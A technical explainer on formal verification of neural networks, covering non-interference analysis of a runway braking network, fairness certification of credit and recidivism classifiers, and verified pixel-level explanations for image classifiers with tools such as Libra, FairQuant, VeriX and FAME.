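In the runway network, one box has weight, temperature and wind between 0 and 1, speed between 0.5 and 1, slope between −1 and 0, and the full range of altitudes. Ten of the network's twelve ReLUs are decided on this box, so the backward pass has at most 4 cases to follow for each class instead of 4,096. A neighbouring box, with temperature between −1 and 0, has the same pattern, so the two boxes are grouped and share a backward pass. The forward passes for different boxes can run at the same time on different processors, and so can the backward passes for different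 groups, which is why the paper's title calls the method perfectly parallel.

### Why a certificate holds, and when an alarm is false

The algorithm's approximations can only make the sets it computes too large. The forward pass computes sets that contain all the values that can occur, so a class it rules out cannot occur, and a ReLU it marks as always active is always active. The backward pass computes, for each class, a set that contains every input leading to that class. If these sets don't overlap after the analysis removes the altitude dimension, the true sets inside them don't overlap either.

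The argument also depends on never cutting the range of the tested input, here altitude. Two inputs that differ only in altitude agree on everything the analysis uses to draw boxes, so they always fall in the same box. If the analysis also cut altitude at 0, it could find that every input in the lower box leads to "land" and every input in the upper box to "go around". It would then accept both boxes and miss that moving from one to the other changes the advice.

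A loose forward pass leads only to more cuts and more unanalysed boxes, not to false alarms. A false alarm can arise in the backward pass, if the enlarged sets overlap where the true ones don't. For example, an analysis might save time by enclosing both cases of a ReLU in a single region, which then includes points that belong to neither. Libra keeps the cases separate, as a union of regions bounded by linear inequalities. This representation is exact for ReLU networks, so an overlap indicates a real influence. For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, the tool has to approximate the curve, so an alarm may be false.

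Even for ReLU networks, the proof assumes exact real arithmetic, and it extends to rounded arithmetic only if the sets allow for rounding. Libra also estimates the size of an affected region by drawing a box around it, so the percentage it reports can be too high although the alarm is correct.

### The answer for altitude

Altitude alone can change the warning. The backward pass finds a counterexample in the box described above, with weight, temperature, speed and wind at 1 and slope at −1. Anyone can check it by hand from the weights that Urban prints:

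| | Altitude −1 | Altitude 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 5.95, 3.11, 1.50 | 6.14, 3.29, 2.19 |
| Second hidden layer | 15.11, 18.60, 15.50 | 17.57, 20.97, 16.75 |
| Third hidden layer | 85.48, 103.51, 111.98 | 95.32, 117.36, 126.00 |
| Fourth hidden layer | 727.01, 0, 0 | 818.32, 0, 0 |
| Braking distance d | 1,656.14 | 1,864.15 |
| Advice | land | go around |

The second distance exceeds the runway length by only 0.15, but this is far more than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, so the counterexample also works on a real machine. However, 1,864.15 is the largest distance the network can produce for any input in the region, and the distance drops below 1,864 a short way from this corner in every direction. With the other five inputs at these extreme values, the advice changes at a scaled altitude of about 0.9985. If the other five inputs are drawn uniformly from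 their ranges, altitude can change the advice for only about 2 combinations in 10²⁰.

Random testing would almost never find such a case. A search that keeps moving the inputs in whichever direction increases d might reach the corner quickly, but it could not show that there are no other such cases.

The result depends on the runway's length as much as on the input region. Urban also analyses the network with a length of 2,500. A single forward pass over the whole region then proves that the network always outputs "land", so no input, including altitude, can change the advice. She presumably chose 1,864 because it is just under the largest possible distance, so that both outputs occur.

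Altitude alone can change the warning, but it rarely does, and a plain yes to the question leaves this out. Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024) address this weakness for programs in general with an analysis that separates inputs by the size of their effect on the outcome. Urban also uses the runway network to ask which inputs, and which ReLUs, are sufficient to determine a single decision.

### Why combining two kinds of bounds helps

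The forward pass can use intervals, linear expressions or paired linear bounds, as described in the introduction. The literature calls each kind of set an abstract domain, and the version with paired bounds that Urban uses is called DeepPoly. For the runway of 2,500, she compares the limits each domain gives for the score for "land" minus the score for "go around". A lower limit above 0 proves that the network always outputs "land".

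| Sets used in the forward pass | Range of the difference |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −6,171.35 to 5,000.00 |
| Linear expressions | −6,171.35 to 5,000.00 |
| Paired linear bounds | −1,424.80 to 9,072.12 |
| Linear expressions and paired bounds combined | 670.04 to 5,000.00 |

None of the three gives a proof by itself. Running two of them separately and comparing their final ranges wouldn't help either, because the overlap still starts at −1,424.80. The combination succeeds because the two methods exchange results at every unit. Each computes a range, the analysis keeps the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits, and both methods continue from there. Mazzucato and Urban (2021) added this construction, called a reduced product, to Libra in *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*.

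Neither the paired bounds nor the linear expressions are tighter for every unit in the last hidden layer. The second unit always outputs 0, because its weights are all negative, it has no bias, and its incoming values are never negative. Intervals and linear expressions both establish this. The paired bounds give the unit a range from 0 to 118.63, because their lower line for an undecided ReLU can go below 0, which allows negative incoming values. The paired bounds are tighter for the first unit, whose true maximum is 818.32. They give an upper limit of 950.38, while the linear expressions give 1,054.08.

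Tighter bounds also make the full analysis faster. The next table shows results for the runway of 1,864, with altitude as the tested input. Each cell gives the share of the input space that the tool analysed and the time it took.

| L | U | Intervals | Linear expressions | Paired bounds | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 46.9%, 0.08 s | 46.9%, 0.14 s | 68.8%, 0.26 s | 90.6%, 0.26 s |
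| 1 | 6 | 46.9%, 0.16 s | 46.9%, 0.31 s | 68.8%, 0.51 s | 90.6%, 0.35 s |
| 0.5 | 2 | 76.9%, 8.88 s | 89.2%, 5.76 s | 100%, 2.60 s | 100%, 2.10 s |
| 0.5 | 6 | 84.4%, 64.67 s | 89.9%, 40.90 s | 100%, 2.65 s | 100%, 2.10 s |

At L = 1, the analysis can halve each of the five other inputs once, which gives at most 32 boxes, so 46.9% corresponds to 15 boxes. Accepting six undecided ReLUs instead of two does not raise the percentage here. At L = 0.5, it raises the interval version's percentage by 7.5 points but takes seven times as long. The combined version needs about two seconds for the whole space because its forward pass settles more boxes and leaves less work for the slow backward pass.

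A larger U can even save time. Urban and colleagues analyzed a 20-ReLU network for credit screening, using intervals and L = 0.125. When they raised U from 4 to 10, coverage rose from 97.13% to 100%, and the time fell from over three and a half hours to 1 hour 40 minutes. The analysis could stop cutting much earlier and finished with 428 boxes instead of 12,449.

In these results, "analysed" means that the tool reached a verdict, which may be an alarm rather than a certificate that altitude has no influence. The combined version analyses 100% of the runway network's input space, including the counterexample. Nor is the unanalysed part evidence of influence. At L = 1, altitude can change the advice in only one of the 32 boxes, but the interval version leaves 17 without a verdict. A report on such an analysis should therefore give the share certified, the share with alarms and the share left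 open.

### Choosing which input to cut

Libra's original strategy takes the inputs in turn, regardless of how much they matter. In the runway network it cuts weight first, then temperature, and reaches slope last, although slope affects the braking distance much more than temperature does.

Durand, Lemesle and colleagues (2022) proposed a better order in *ReCIPH*, short for "Relational Coefficients for Input Partitioning Heuristic". The forward pass with linear bounds already produces a formula that relates the difference between the two scores to the inputs. Over the whole region of the runway network, the coefficients in this formula are 17 for weight, 9 for temperature, 293 for speed, 14 for wind and −309 for slope. ReCIPH cuts the input with the largest coefficient, ignoring the sign, so it starts with slope. It then computes new coefficients for the smaller boxes and cuts speed next,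 because speed now has the largest coefficient, 824. ReCIPH can cut different boxes along different inputs, so it makes cuts where they are likely to tighten the result.

At L = 1 and U = 2, this order raises the coverage of the paired bounds from 68.8% to 87.5% and cuts the time from 0.26 to 0.11 seconds. The combined version still covers 90.6% but takes half the time. The reduction in work is greater on larger problems. In tests that included the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and an industrial case, *ReCIPH* reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of ten to a hundred.

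Even a well-chosen cut does not guarantee tighter bounds. Over the whole region, the paired bounds put the score for "land" between about −1,362 and 3,886. After several cuts in the original order, one of the much smaller boxes has a range from −2,159 to 4,480. This is probably due to the rule for undecided ReLUs, which uses either 0 or the incoming value as the lower line, depending on which side of zero the range extends further. A smaller box can switch that choice to a line that gives looser bounds in later layers. The looser range is still correct, and an analysis can avoid losing precision by also keeping the range of the larger box.

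*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) proposes cuts that depend on several inputs at once, such as a limit on a weighted sum of speed and slope. An analysis of altitude could use such cuts as long as the sum excludes altitude. Otherwise, two inputs that differ only in altitude could fall on different sides of the cut, and the certificate would no longer hold.

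### Larger networks and smaller questions

The runway network has 12 ReLUs. To illustrate how the method scales, Urban's September 2025 slides give figures for networks with 80, 320 and 1,280 ReLUs. The figures come from 2019 experiments by Urban and colleagues on a different task, predicting a person's income from 23 inputs based on census records. The researchers used a 12-core machine with a 13-hour limit, L = 0.25, and U equal to a tenth of the number of ReLUs. The table shows their results with linear expressions in the forward pass, including a 20-ReLU network from the same experiment.

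| ReLUs | Whole space: share analysed | Time | 1% of the space: share of it analysed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 1 h 29 min | 100% | 5 min |
| 80 | 61.4% | 10 h 25 min | 99.3% | 4 min |
| 320 | 24.3% | 9 h 42 min | 98.2% | 21 min |
| 1,280 | 0% | over 13 h | 98.7% | 3 h 32 min |

The 1% region consists of people in one age range, of one race and with one kind of employer. The analysis covers almost all of this region even for a network with 1,280 ReLUs, but less than two thirds of the whole space for a network with 80. Urban and colleagues conclude that the size of the region affects performance more than the size of the network. The analysis time still rises with network size, from about 4 minutes in the second row to over three and a half hours in the last.

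For the three larger networks, everything analysed in the 1% region is certified, because the forward pass found only one possible class in every completed box. The same is true of the 24.3% for 320 ReLUs. For 80 ReLUs on the whole space, 102 of the 5,156 completed boxes needed the backward pass, so the 61.4% may include some alarms.

The choice of sets matters even more at these sizes than in the runway network. With 80 ReLUs, intervals covered 0.05% of the whole space and linear expressions covered 61.4%. The paired bounds, which did better than linear expressions on the runway network, covered 43.7% before the time limit. DeepPoly is designed to prove properties of small neighbourhoods around one input, and it tends to lose its advantage on very large boxes.

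The number of boxes limits the method, and better bounds can only postpone that limit. With five inputs to cut, each halving of L multiplies the possible number of boxes by 32, from 32 at L = 1 to 1,024 at 0.5 and 32,768 at 0.25. With 20 inputs, halving each one once gives more than a million boxes. The method therefore suits networks that take a handful of measurements as inputs. For a network that takes even a small image of 784 pixels, it cannot answer a question about the whole input space unless the forward pass can settle nearly all of that space without cutting.

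## Classifiers that judge people: how much does a protected attribute matter?

The test that Urban applies to altitude also works for an applicant's age or sex. A credit network satisfies causal fairness if changing a protected attribute, with every other input fixed, never changes the class it assigns. Causal fairness is a form of non-interference, and later papers mostly call it individual fairness. Networks usually represent a category such as race by several inputs, with a 1 for the value that applies and 0 for the others, so the analysis has to change these inputs together.

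### Age still matters after training on fair data

Urban and colleagues wanted to know roughly what their tool Libra should find, so they edited the training data. In German Credit, a dataset that rates loan applicants as good or bad risks, they kept the largest group of applicants who shared one value of the protected attribute, age, and added a copy of each applicant with every other value. In the resulting data, no two applicants who differ only in age have different ratings. For a second version, they gave bad ratings at random to people aged 60 or over who asked for more than €1,000, until 20% of the entries had a counterpart that differed only in age and rating.

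They trained eight networks on each version of the data, each with 17 inputs and 20 ReLUs, and analysed the whole input space. For loans above €1,000, age could change the class on a median of 6.7% of the space after training on the fair data and 23.4% after training on the biased data. For smaller loans, which make up 4% of the space, the figures were 0.19% and 0.45%. The analysis certified that age cannot change the class on the rest of the space, which is roughly 93% for a typical network trained on fair data and 76% for one trained on biased data. The slowest analysis took almost 17 hours.

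The 6.7% is the more surprising result, because the fair data contained no case in which age mattered. Urban and colleagues attribute it to training on a small sample of the input space, which can leave the network inaccurate elsewhere. A network trained on cleaned data therefore still needs to be checked.

Urban and colleagues also tested networks trained on COMPAS, a dataset of scores that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. They added racial bias to one version of the data and examined particular groups. For people under 25, race changed the predicted risk on about 0.3% of the whole input space after fair training and 1% after biased training. For white people, the number of previous offences changed it on 17.7% of that group's part of the space after fair training and 25.3% after biased training. Libra measures only how much an input matters, so people have to decide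 whether it should. Urban and colleagues consider the influence of previous offences intended, since a criminal record should affect the prediction.

### Larger networks, and shares instead of verdicts

*Fairify* (Biswas, 2022) tested 25 networks from four outside sources for fairness. Its tool divides the input space into parts, simplifies the network for each part, and passes the result to a solver. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that the tool found counterexamples for 19 of the networks, reached no verdict on six, and verified none. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) later found counterexamples for all 25. If every network fails, a yes-or-no test doesn't distinguish a slightly unfair network from a very unfair one.

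FairQuant therefore reports shares of the input space. For each box of inputs, it computes bounds on the output twice, once for each value of the protected attribute:

- If both calculations allow only one class, and it is the same class, the box is certified.
- If each allows only one class but the classes differ, the attribute changes the outcome for everyone in the box, and the box is falsified.
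- Otherwise, the tool halves the box and tries again, up to 20 times.

After 15 halvings, it also tests up to ten random people in each box. If changing the attribute changes the class for one of them, it stops halving that box and leaves it undecided. The certified and falsified shares are both lower bounds, so the true share of unfair treatment lies between the falsified share and the falsified and undecided shares combined.

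Kim and colleagues ran both tools on 32 networks, with a nominal limit of 30 minutes per network. The table shows four of them.

| Prediction and attribute | Hidden neurons | Fairify: certified | FairQuant: certified | Falsified | Undecided | FairQuant time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 128 | 9.4% | 83.7% | 0% | 16.3% | 12 s |
| Credit risk, age | 100 | 0% | 42.2% | 0% | 57.8% | 32 s |
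| Income, gender | 128 | 0% | 19.1% | 0% | 80.9% | 4 min |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 10,000 | out of memory | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% | 101 s |

A falsified share of 0% is not evidence of fairness. In the income network, FairQuant found no box in which gender changed the class for everyone, but it still found 71,012 counterexamples.

The COMPAS result is less impressive than the network's size suggests. In all seven COMPAS networks, the falsified share equals the number of counterexamples times 0.16%, which implies that the other attributes have only 625 combinations. With two values for the protected attribute, that makes 1,250 inputs, and running the network on all of them would settle the question. This is infeasible for the credit data, where Kim and colleagues count more than 435 trillion possible individuals.

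They also ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on a merged network containing two copies of the original. The verifier found counterexamples within seconds, but a single counterexample doesn't show how many people are affected.

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) searches for counterexamples by using a solver to steer each new test into an unexplored branch of the network. If the search covers every branch without finding a counterexample, this proves that none exists, provided that the solver's formulas represent the network and its inputs exactly. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) measures the share of inputs that are counterexamples for models made of decision trees, counting only inputs that the model classifies with more than a chosen level of confidence.

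*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that repairs a network, starting from a list of people the network treats unfairly. The tool adjusts the earlier layers to narrow the bounds for each person and all similar people, then uses a solver to find new weights for the last layer that give that whole group one class. The guarantee covers only these groups. In measurements over the entire input space, the repair removed about 93% of the unfairness, compared with 73% for the best earlier method.

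Ma and colleagues can also count people as similar if their other attributes differ slightly, such as by a few years of age. This looser rule can only work locally, because if it held for everyone, a chain of small steps could connect any two people, and the network would have to put everyone in the same class.

Zhang and Sun instead start with a network that is provably fair but nearly useless, such as one that gives everyone the same output. They then train it with randomised values of the protected attribute and prove that the updates preserve fairness.

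### Three answers about the same 2%

A small lending rule shows how these ways of measuring influence differ. Let x be income, scaled from 0 to 1, and let s be a protected attribute with the value 0 or 1. The network has one ReLU:

f(x, s) = ReLU(x − 0.02s)

The lender grants the loan if f is at least 0.6. Applicants with s = 0 need an income of 0.60, and those with s = 1 need 0.62. At an income of 0.61, the score is 0.61 for s = 0 and 0.59 for s = 1, so the attribute alone determines the outcome. The last column of the table shows what changes if the lender only considers applicants with incomes of at least 0.7.

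| Question | Incomes from 0 to 1 | Incomes from 0.7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the attribute change the decision? | Yes | No |
| On what share of the income range? | 2% | 0% |
| How far can it move the score? | 0.02 | 0.02 |

FairQuant's method would approach the 2% by repeatedly halving the range. After seven halvings, it would have certified 96.9% of the range and falsified 1.6%, with 1.6% undecided in two boxes around 0.60 and 0.62. Each further halving would also halve the undecided part.

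The share of the input space where a protected attribute matters can differ from the share of people for whom it matters. If it matters only for incomes between 0.60 and 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, that range is 2% of the input space, but it could contain 15% of applicants. Libra and FairQuant assume by default that all inputs are equally likely, but both can use a realistic distribution if someone supplies one.

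*Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis* (Mazzucato, Campion and Urban) presents two measures of an input's effect in an ordinary program. "Outcomes" is the largest number of different outputs that changing one input can produce, and "Range" is the largest distance between those outputs. In the paper's example, a program rates the risk of an aircraft landing from 0 to 3. Changing the speed can produce three different ratings, and changing the approach angle only two, so speed matters more by Outcomes. But the angle can move the rating from 0 to 3, while speed can move it only from 0 to 2, so the angle matters more by Range.

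The analysis divides the possible outputs into groups and works backwards from each group to the inputs that might produce it. This gives an upper limit on the true effect. For a loan decision with two possible results, Outcomes can only be 1 or 2, so it only shows whether the protected attribute can change the decision. Range is more useful when applied to the score, where it gives 0.02. Both measures take the worst case, so they can't distinguish an effect on 2% of applicants from the same effect on 90%.

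Range leads naturally to a version of non-interference with a tolerance ε:

for all x, x′ in R: if x and x′ differ at most in the attribute, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

The lending rule satisfies this for ε = 0.02 but not for ε = 0.01. Urban presents partial abstract non-interference, a more general form from 2025. Here the two inputs only need to share some chosen property, such as an income bracket, and the tolerance can apply to a property of the output instead of its exact value.

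She also connects the tolerance to the precision of an analysis. If an analyst replaces s with 0.5 in every input, each applicant's score shifts by at most 0.01. Two applicants who differ only in s become identical after the replacement, so their original scores differ by at most 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. In general, if a simplification of the inputs never shifts the output by more than ε, any two inputs that it makes identical have original outputs within 2ε of each other.

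If a proof shows that changing the protected attribute moves a score by at most 0.02, it also shows that the change cannot alter the decision for anyone whose score is more than 0.02 from the cutoff. Applicants closer to the cutoff have no such guarantee, and the applicant who scored 0.61 loses the whole loan over a difference of 0.02.

### Why support vector machines are easier

A linear support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and chooses one of two classes according to the sign of the total. It has no hidden layers or ReLUs that switch, so the weights show exactly how far each input can move the score. The lending rule is almost a linear SVM, with weights of 1 for income and −0.02 for the attribute, so the attribute is a fiftieth as important as income.

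Other SVMs compare an input with stored training examples through a curved function, called a kernel, and have no such weights. For these, Pal, Ranzato and colleagues (2022), in *Abstract Interpretation-Based Feature Importance for SVMs*, compute the score over a whole region as a formula:

a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + aₙεₙ + aᵣεᵣ

The terms ε₁ to εₙ stand for the inputs, and εᵣ collects the errors from approximating curved functions. Each ε can take any value from −1 to 1. The importance of input i is the size of aᵢ. A linear SVM has no error term, so the importance is exact. For other SVMs, the measure leaves out aᵣ, so an input with an importance of 0 could still influence the score. In those cases the measure is an estimate, like the attribution scores described in the introduction, although it covers a region rather than a point.

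It also took about 0.2 seconds on COMPAS. Permutation importance, which shuffles one attribute's values and measures the loss of accuracy, took between 33 minutes and over three hours.

Pal and colleagues use the full formula, including the error term, to prove that a person's class stays the same when a protected category changes or when numerical attributes shift slightly. The share of people in a test set for whom the proof succeeds is a lower limit. When a proof fails, they search for a counterexample, which gives an upper limit. With linear SVMs, the two limits coincide on three of five datasets, including COMPAS, where both are 94.9%. With a polynomial kernel, the COMPAS limits are far apart, at 0.09% and 71.4%, mostly because the approximation is less precise. With a radial basis function kernel, which also produces a curved model, they are 89.3% and 93.0%. That kernel gives much wider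 gaps on two of the other datasets, so the precision for curved models depends on both the kernel and the data.

### The postcode objection

A network can be provably independent of an attribute and still discriminate through inputs that correlate with it. Suppose the lender removes s and instead subtracts 0.02 for applicants from a certain postcode area. At every income level, 90% of people with s = 1 and 10% of people with s = 0 live there. Because s is no longer an input, independence is trivial to prove. Yet between incomes of 0.60 and 0.62, the rule refuses 90% of people with s = 1 and 10% of people with s = 0.

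Real data contain even closer substitutes for a protected attribute. The Adult income dataset has a "relationship" attribute with the values "husband" and "wife", and Pal and colleagues found that these two values had different importance in their models. A test that changes a person's sex but leaves "husband" in place can miss this influence.

Urban and colleagues raise the postcode problem and reply that the analyst chooses which inputs count as sensitive, and can choose the postcode. In the lending example, testing the postcode reports an effect on 2% of the income range, the same share as for the original attribute. The analyst can also test several inputs as a group.

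The reply is sound, but someone has to know which inputs act as substitutes, because the verifier can't find them. Zhang and Sun note that correlations between sensitive and other attributes make the two hard to separate. A postcode may also carry information that a lender can legitimately use, such as local property values, and requiring the postcode to have no influence removes that information too. If an analyst treats every correlated input as sensitive, the network may have little left to base a prediction on.

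Urban and colleagues argue that deleting a protected attribute can't always replace verifying independence from it, because a model sometimes needs the attribute. Their example is a lender that may consider age only for applicants above a certain age. Deleting age would prevent that use, but a proof restricted to younger applicants can show that age has no influence on the model's decisions about them.

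A successful proof shows that the network treats two people alike if they differ only in the protected attribute. It does not show that approval rates are similar across groups (group fairness), or that the remaining inputs are fair grounds for a decision. A counterexample is more conclusive, because it identifies a possible applicant whose result changes when only the protected attribute changes.

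## Image classifiers: which pixels are enough to fix the answer?

An applicant rejected by a bank usually wants to know what decided their own case, not what holds for every applicant. A sufficient set of inputs gives a provable answer. As long as those inputs keep their current values, the decision cannot change, even if other inputs do. All the inputs together always form such a set, so the task is to find a smaller one.

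### Freeing one input at a time

The deletion algorithm does this with a verifier and a single pass over the inputs:

1. Fix every input at its present value.
2. Free one input, so that it can take any value in the region, together with any inputs that are already free.
3. Ask the verifier whether the decision can now change.
4. If the verifier proves that it cannot, leave the input free. Otherwise, fix it again for good.
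5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other input. The inputs that are still fixed at the end form a sufficient set.

With an exact verifier, one pass also makes the set minimal. The algorithm keeps an input only if freeing it would let the decision change. Inputs already freed stay free, so freeing a kept input after the pass would still let the decision change.

Urban runs the algorithm on the runway network, for an aircraft with weight, temperature, speed and wind at 1, and altitude and slope at −1. The network's advice is to land. The algorithm can let weight and temperature vary, but not altitude, because raising altitude to 1 changes the advice to a go-around. It can then let speed, wind and slope vary too, so fixing altitude alone is enough to guarantee the advice to land.

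In this case the order of the inputs makes no difference. Changing only the altitude changes the advice, so every sufficient set must contain altitude. Altitude alone is sufficient, so it is the only minimal set and therefore the minimum.

If the verifier uses only intervals, the same procedure returns altitude, speed and slope, because fixing altitude alone leaves the output bound too loose. With the weights that Urban prints and only altitude fixed, intervals give an upper bound of about 5,100 on the braking distance, although the true distance never exceeds the runway length of 1,864. More than half of that bound comes from one unit in the last hidden layer, which adds 1.2 times one value from the layer before and subtracts 2.5 times another. In the real network these two values tend to rise together, which keeps the unit low, but intervals do not capture that connection. Once speed and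 slope are also fixed, the ranges are narrow enough to show that the unit is inactive, and the bound falls to 1,656.

Linear expressions also leave three inputs fixed, while paired linear bounds leave two, altitude and either speed or slope. All these sets are sufficient, so none of the answers is false. But speed and slope are included only because the bounds are loose, so someone who reads a set as a list of reasons for the network's output would be misled.

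In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) save computation by trying intervals at every step and calling an exact solver only when the intervals fail. The intervals also show that some ReLUs cannot switch, which simplifies the solver's problem. This reduced the time per explanation by up to 89% and kept the sets minimal.

### From six inputs to a thousand pixels

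In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) applied the deletion algorithm to images. Their tool lets each free pixel move up or down by at most a chosen amount ε, such as 5% of the brightness scale. When an exact verifier finds that freeing a pixel could change the network's answer, it also supplies a counterexample, an image that gets a different answer even though only that pixel and the free ones have changed, each by at most ε.

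On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the sets of pixels that are enough to fix the answer often include black background pixels as well as white strokes. This makes sense because a 2 with extra white pixels in the right places could be an 8 or a 0.

The order in which the algorithm visits the pixels strongly affects the size of the set, because each pixel it frees makes the later ones harder to free. VeriX therefore changes each pixel separately, measures how much the network's confidence changes, and starts with the pixels that have the smallest effect. The sets for digits then contain 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order.

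The choice of verifier also affects the set's size and the running time. When Wu and colleagues replaced the exact verifier with linear bounds, the average set for digits grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. For traffic signs from the GTSRB collection, where ε was only 0.5%, the sets grew by just 8%. Linear bounds are tighter over smaller regions, so using them enlarges the sets less when ε is small.

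*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, which improves the order in which pixels are checked and the search itself. To choose the order, VeriX+ lets one pixel at a time vary by ε and computes a lower bound on the score of the current class. The pixels that leave this bound highest come first. VeriX+ then checks whether half of the pixels can be freed together. If not, it splits that half and tries again. This gives the same result as checking the pixels one by one in that order, but large groups of unimportant pixels need only a few checks. VeriX+ also compares the current class with the most likely alternative first, because a failed comparison ends the check.

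The table shows averages for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Images | VeriX: pixels in set | Time | VeriX+: pixels in set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 105.7 | 439 s | 100.8 | 42 s |
| Traffic signs | 569.0 | 1,898 s | 355.8 | 251 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 664.8 | 1,617 s | 553.5 | 371 s |

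The new order produces the smaller sets, and the search by halves accounts for most of the time saved. The networks are very small. The dense network for classifying digits that Wu and colleagues also tested has two hidden layers of ten units each.

### TaxiNet: where is the centreline?

VeriX also works for networks that output a number. TaxiNet is a dataset for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway using a camera on its right wing. A preprocessing step crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose and shrinks the picture to 27 × 54 greyscale pixels. A dense network takes these 1,458 values and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller uses the estimate to correct the aircraft's position. The estimate is off by at most 20 centimetres in the six examples that Wu and colleagues show.

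For such a network, a set of pixels is sufficient if fixing its pixels keeps the estimate within a chosen tolerance, ε. With ε at 5%, the sufficient sets cover the centreline and the more distant edge line. They also include an empty patch at the bottom centre of the picture, where the centreline would appear if the aircraft were in a different position.

The proof holds only while the pixels in the set keep their exact values, and a change of brightness with the weather would alter those pixels too. The results therefore don't support Wu and colleagues' suggestion that modest disturbances of this kind would not compromise taxiing. To cover a uniform change of brightness, an analyst would have to verify the estimate with every pixel free to change.

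### Why separate proofs do not add up

VeriX and VeriX+ have to run their checks in sequence, since each check depends on which pixels are already free. Testing every pixel separately in parallel, then freeing all those that pass, would be faster but unsound, because pixels that are safe to free individually may not be safe to free together. For example, suppose an alarm sounds when x1 + x2 is above 1.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1. At (0, 0) the alarm is silent. Freeing either input alone raises the sum to at most 1, so each passes its own test. With both free, the sum can reach 2 and the alarm can sound.

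Results showing that a pixel must stay fixed can be combined. If freeing one more pixel lets the decision change, that pixel must stay fixed as long as the pixels already freed remain free, regardless of the test results for other pixels.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, get around the problem by asking the verifier for more than a yes or no. Linear bounds already contain an estimate of how much each pixel can contribute to a change of class, and these contributions can be added. For each rival class i, the bounds give a linear formula that the rival's score minus the current class's score can never exceed. Let bᵢ be the value of that formula for the original image, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that pixel j can add to it. If pixel j has weight wᵢⱼ in the formula and can move by ε in either direction, then cᵢⱼ = ε|wᵢⱼ|. A set A of pixels can be free all at once if

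Φ(A) = maxᵢ (bᵢ + Σⱼ∈A cᵢⱼ) ≤ 0

because then no rival's score can overtake the current class. Boumazouza and colleagues call this the batch certificate. For the alarm, b is −1.5 and each input can add 1. One free input gives −0.5, which passes, and two give 0.5, which does not.

Freeing as many pixels as possible under this condition is a form of the knapsack problem. Each rival class is a knapsack with capacity −bᵢ, and each pixel takes up some room in all of them. An exact solution takes too long when there are many pixels and classes, so FAME normally chooses greedily. For each pixel, it finds the largest share of any knapsack that the pixel would fill, then frees the pixel for which this share is smallest.

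In an example from the paper, two rivals have capacities of 10 and 20, and freeing each of three pixels would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of them. The largest share of either capacity that each pixel uses is 40%, 70% and 30%, so FAME frees the third pixel first. It can then free the first pixel, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing the second pixel too would bring the first rival's total to 12, above its capacity of 10, so that pixel stays fixed. On the digit and traffic-sign networks, a single greedy round came within nine pixels of the best possible choice on average and was about ten times faster.

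### A region that shrinks

Linear bounds that allow every pixel to vary at once are often too loose for the batch certificate to free any pixels. bᵢ can be positive even with no pixel free. But most of the images these bounds cover are irrelevant if the algorithm is going to free only some of the pixels. FAME therefore computes bounds over the images in which at most m pixels differ from the original, and uses them to free at most m pixels. It tries different values of m and keeps the largest batch that passes. Then it repeats the process over a region where that batch is free and at most m of the remaining pixels vary. When no further batch passes, it tests the remaining pixels individually.

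At that point linear bounds cannot free any more pixels, but an exact verifier might. To measure how far the set is from a minimal one, Boumazouza and colleagues first run adversarial attacks, fast searches for counterexamples. If an attack succeeds when one more pixel is free, that pixel has to stay in the set. The number of pixels with neither a proof nor a counterexample is an upper limit on how many more the set could lose. VeriX+ then resolves these remaining pixels with an exact verifier.

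This limit averaged 44 pixels for the dense digit network and 104 for the convolutional one, but VeriX+ removed an average of only 0.7 and 8.6 pixels, respectively. It removed almost none for the traffic-sign networks. So the sets from linear bounds were much closer to minimal than one could tell from the attacks alone.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, linear bounds only | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
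| Digits, dense | 280.2 pixels, 13.9 s | 225.1 pixels, 8.8 s | 224.4 pixels, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 pixels, 56.7 s | 122.1 pixels, 5.6 s | 113.5 pixels, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, dense | 313.4 pixels, 56.2 s | 332.7 pixels, 5.3 s | 332.7 pixels, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338.3 pixels, 185.0 s | 322.4 pixels, 7.4 s | 322.4 pixels, 138.1 s |

FAME's sets can be smaller than VeriX+'s, even though VeriX+ is designed to find minimal sets. No pixel can be dropped from a minimal set without losing the guarantee, but a different set may still have fewer pixels. The two tools can reach different sets because they free pixels in different orders.

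FAME's speed gain over VeriX+ is convincing because both tools ran on the same machine, but its gain in set size is less certain. Wu and colleagues reported average sets of 179.5 and 100.8 pixels for VeriX+ on the two digit networks. Boumazouza and colleagues used the same networks and the same ε, but their runs of VeriX+ gave 280.2 and 159.8. If the original figures are right, VeriX+ finds smaller sets for digits than FAME. FAME's sets are also larger for the dense traffic-sign network. When no batch passes, FAME searches with only its linear bounds, which are looser than the exact verifier in VeriX+.

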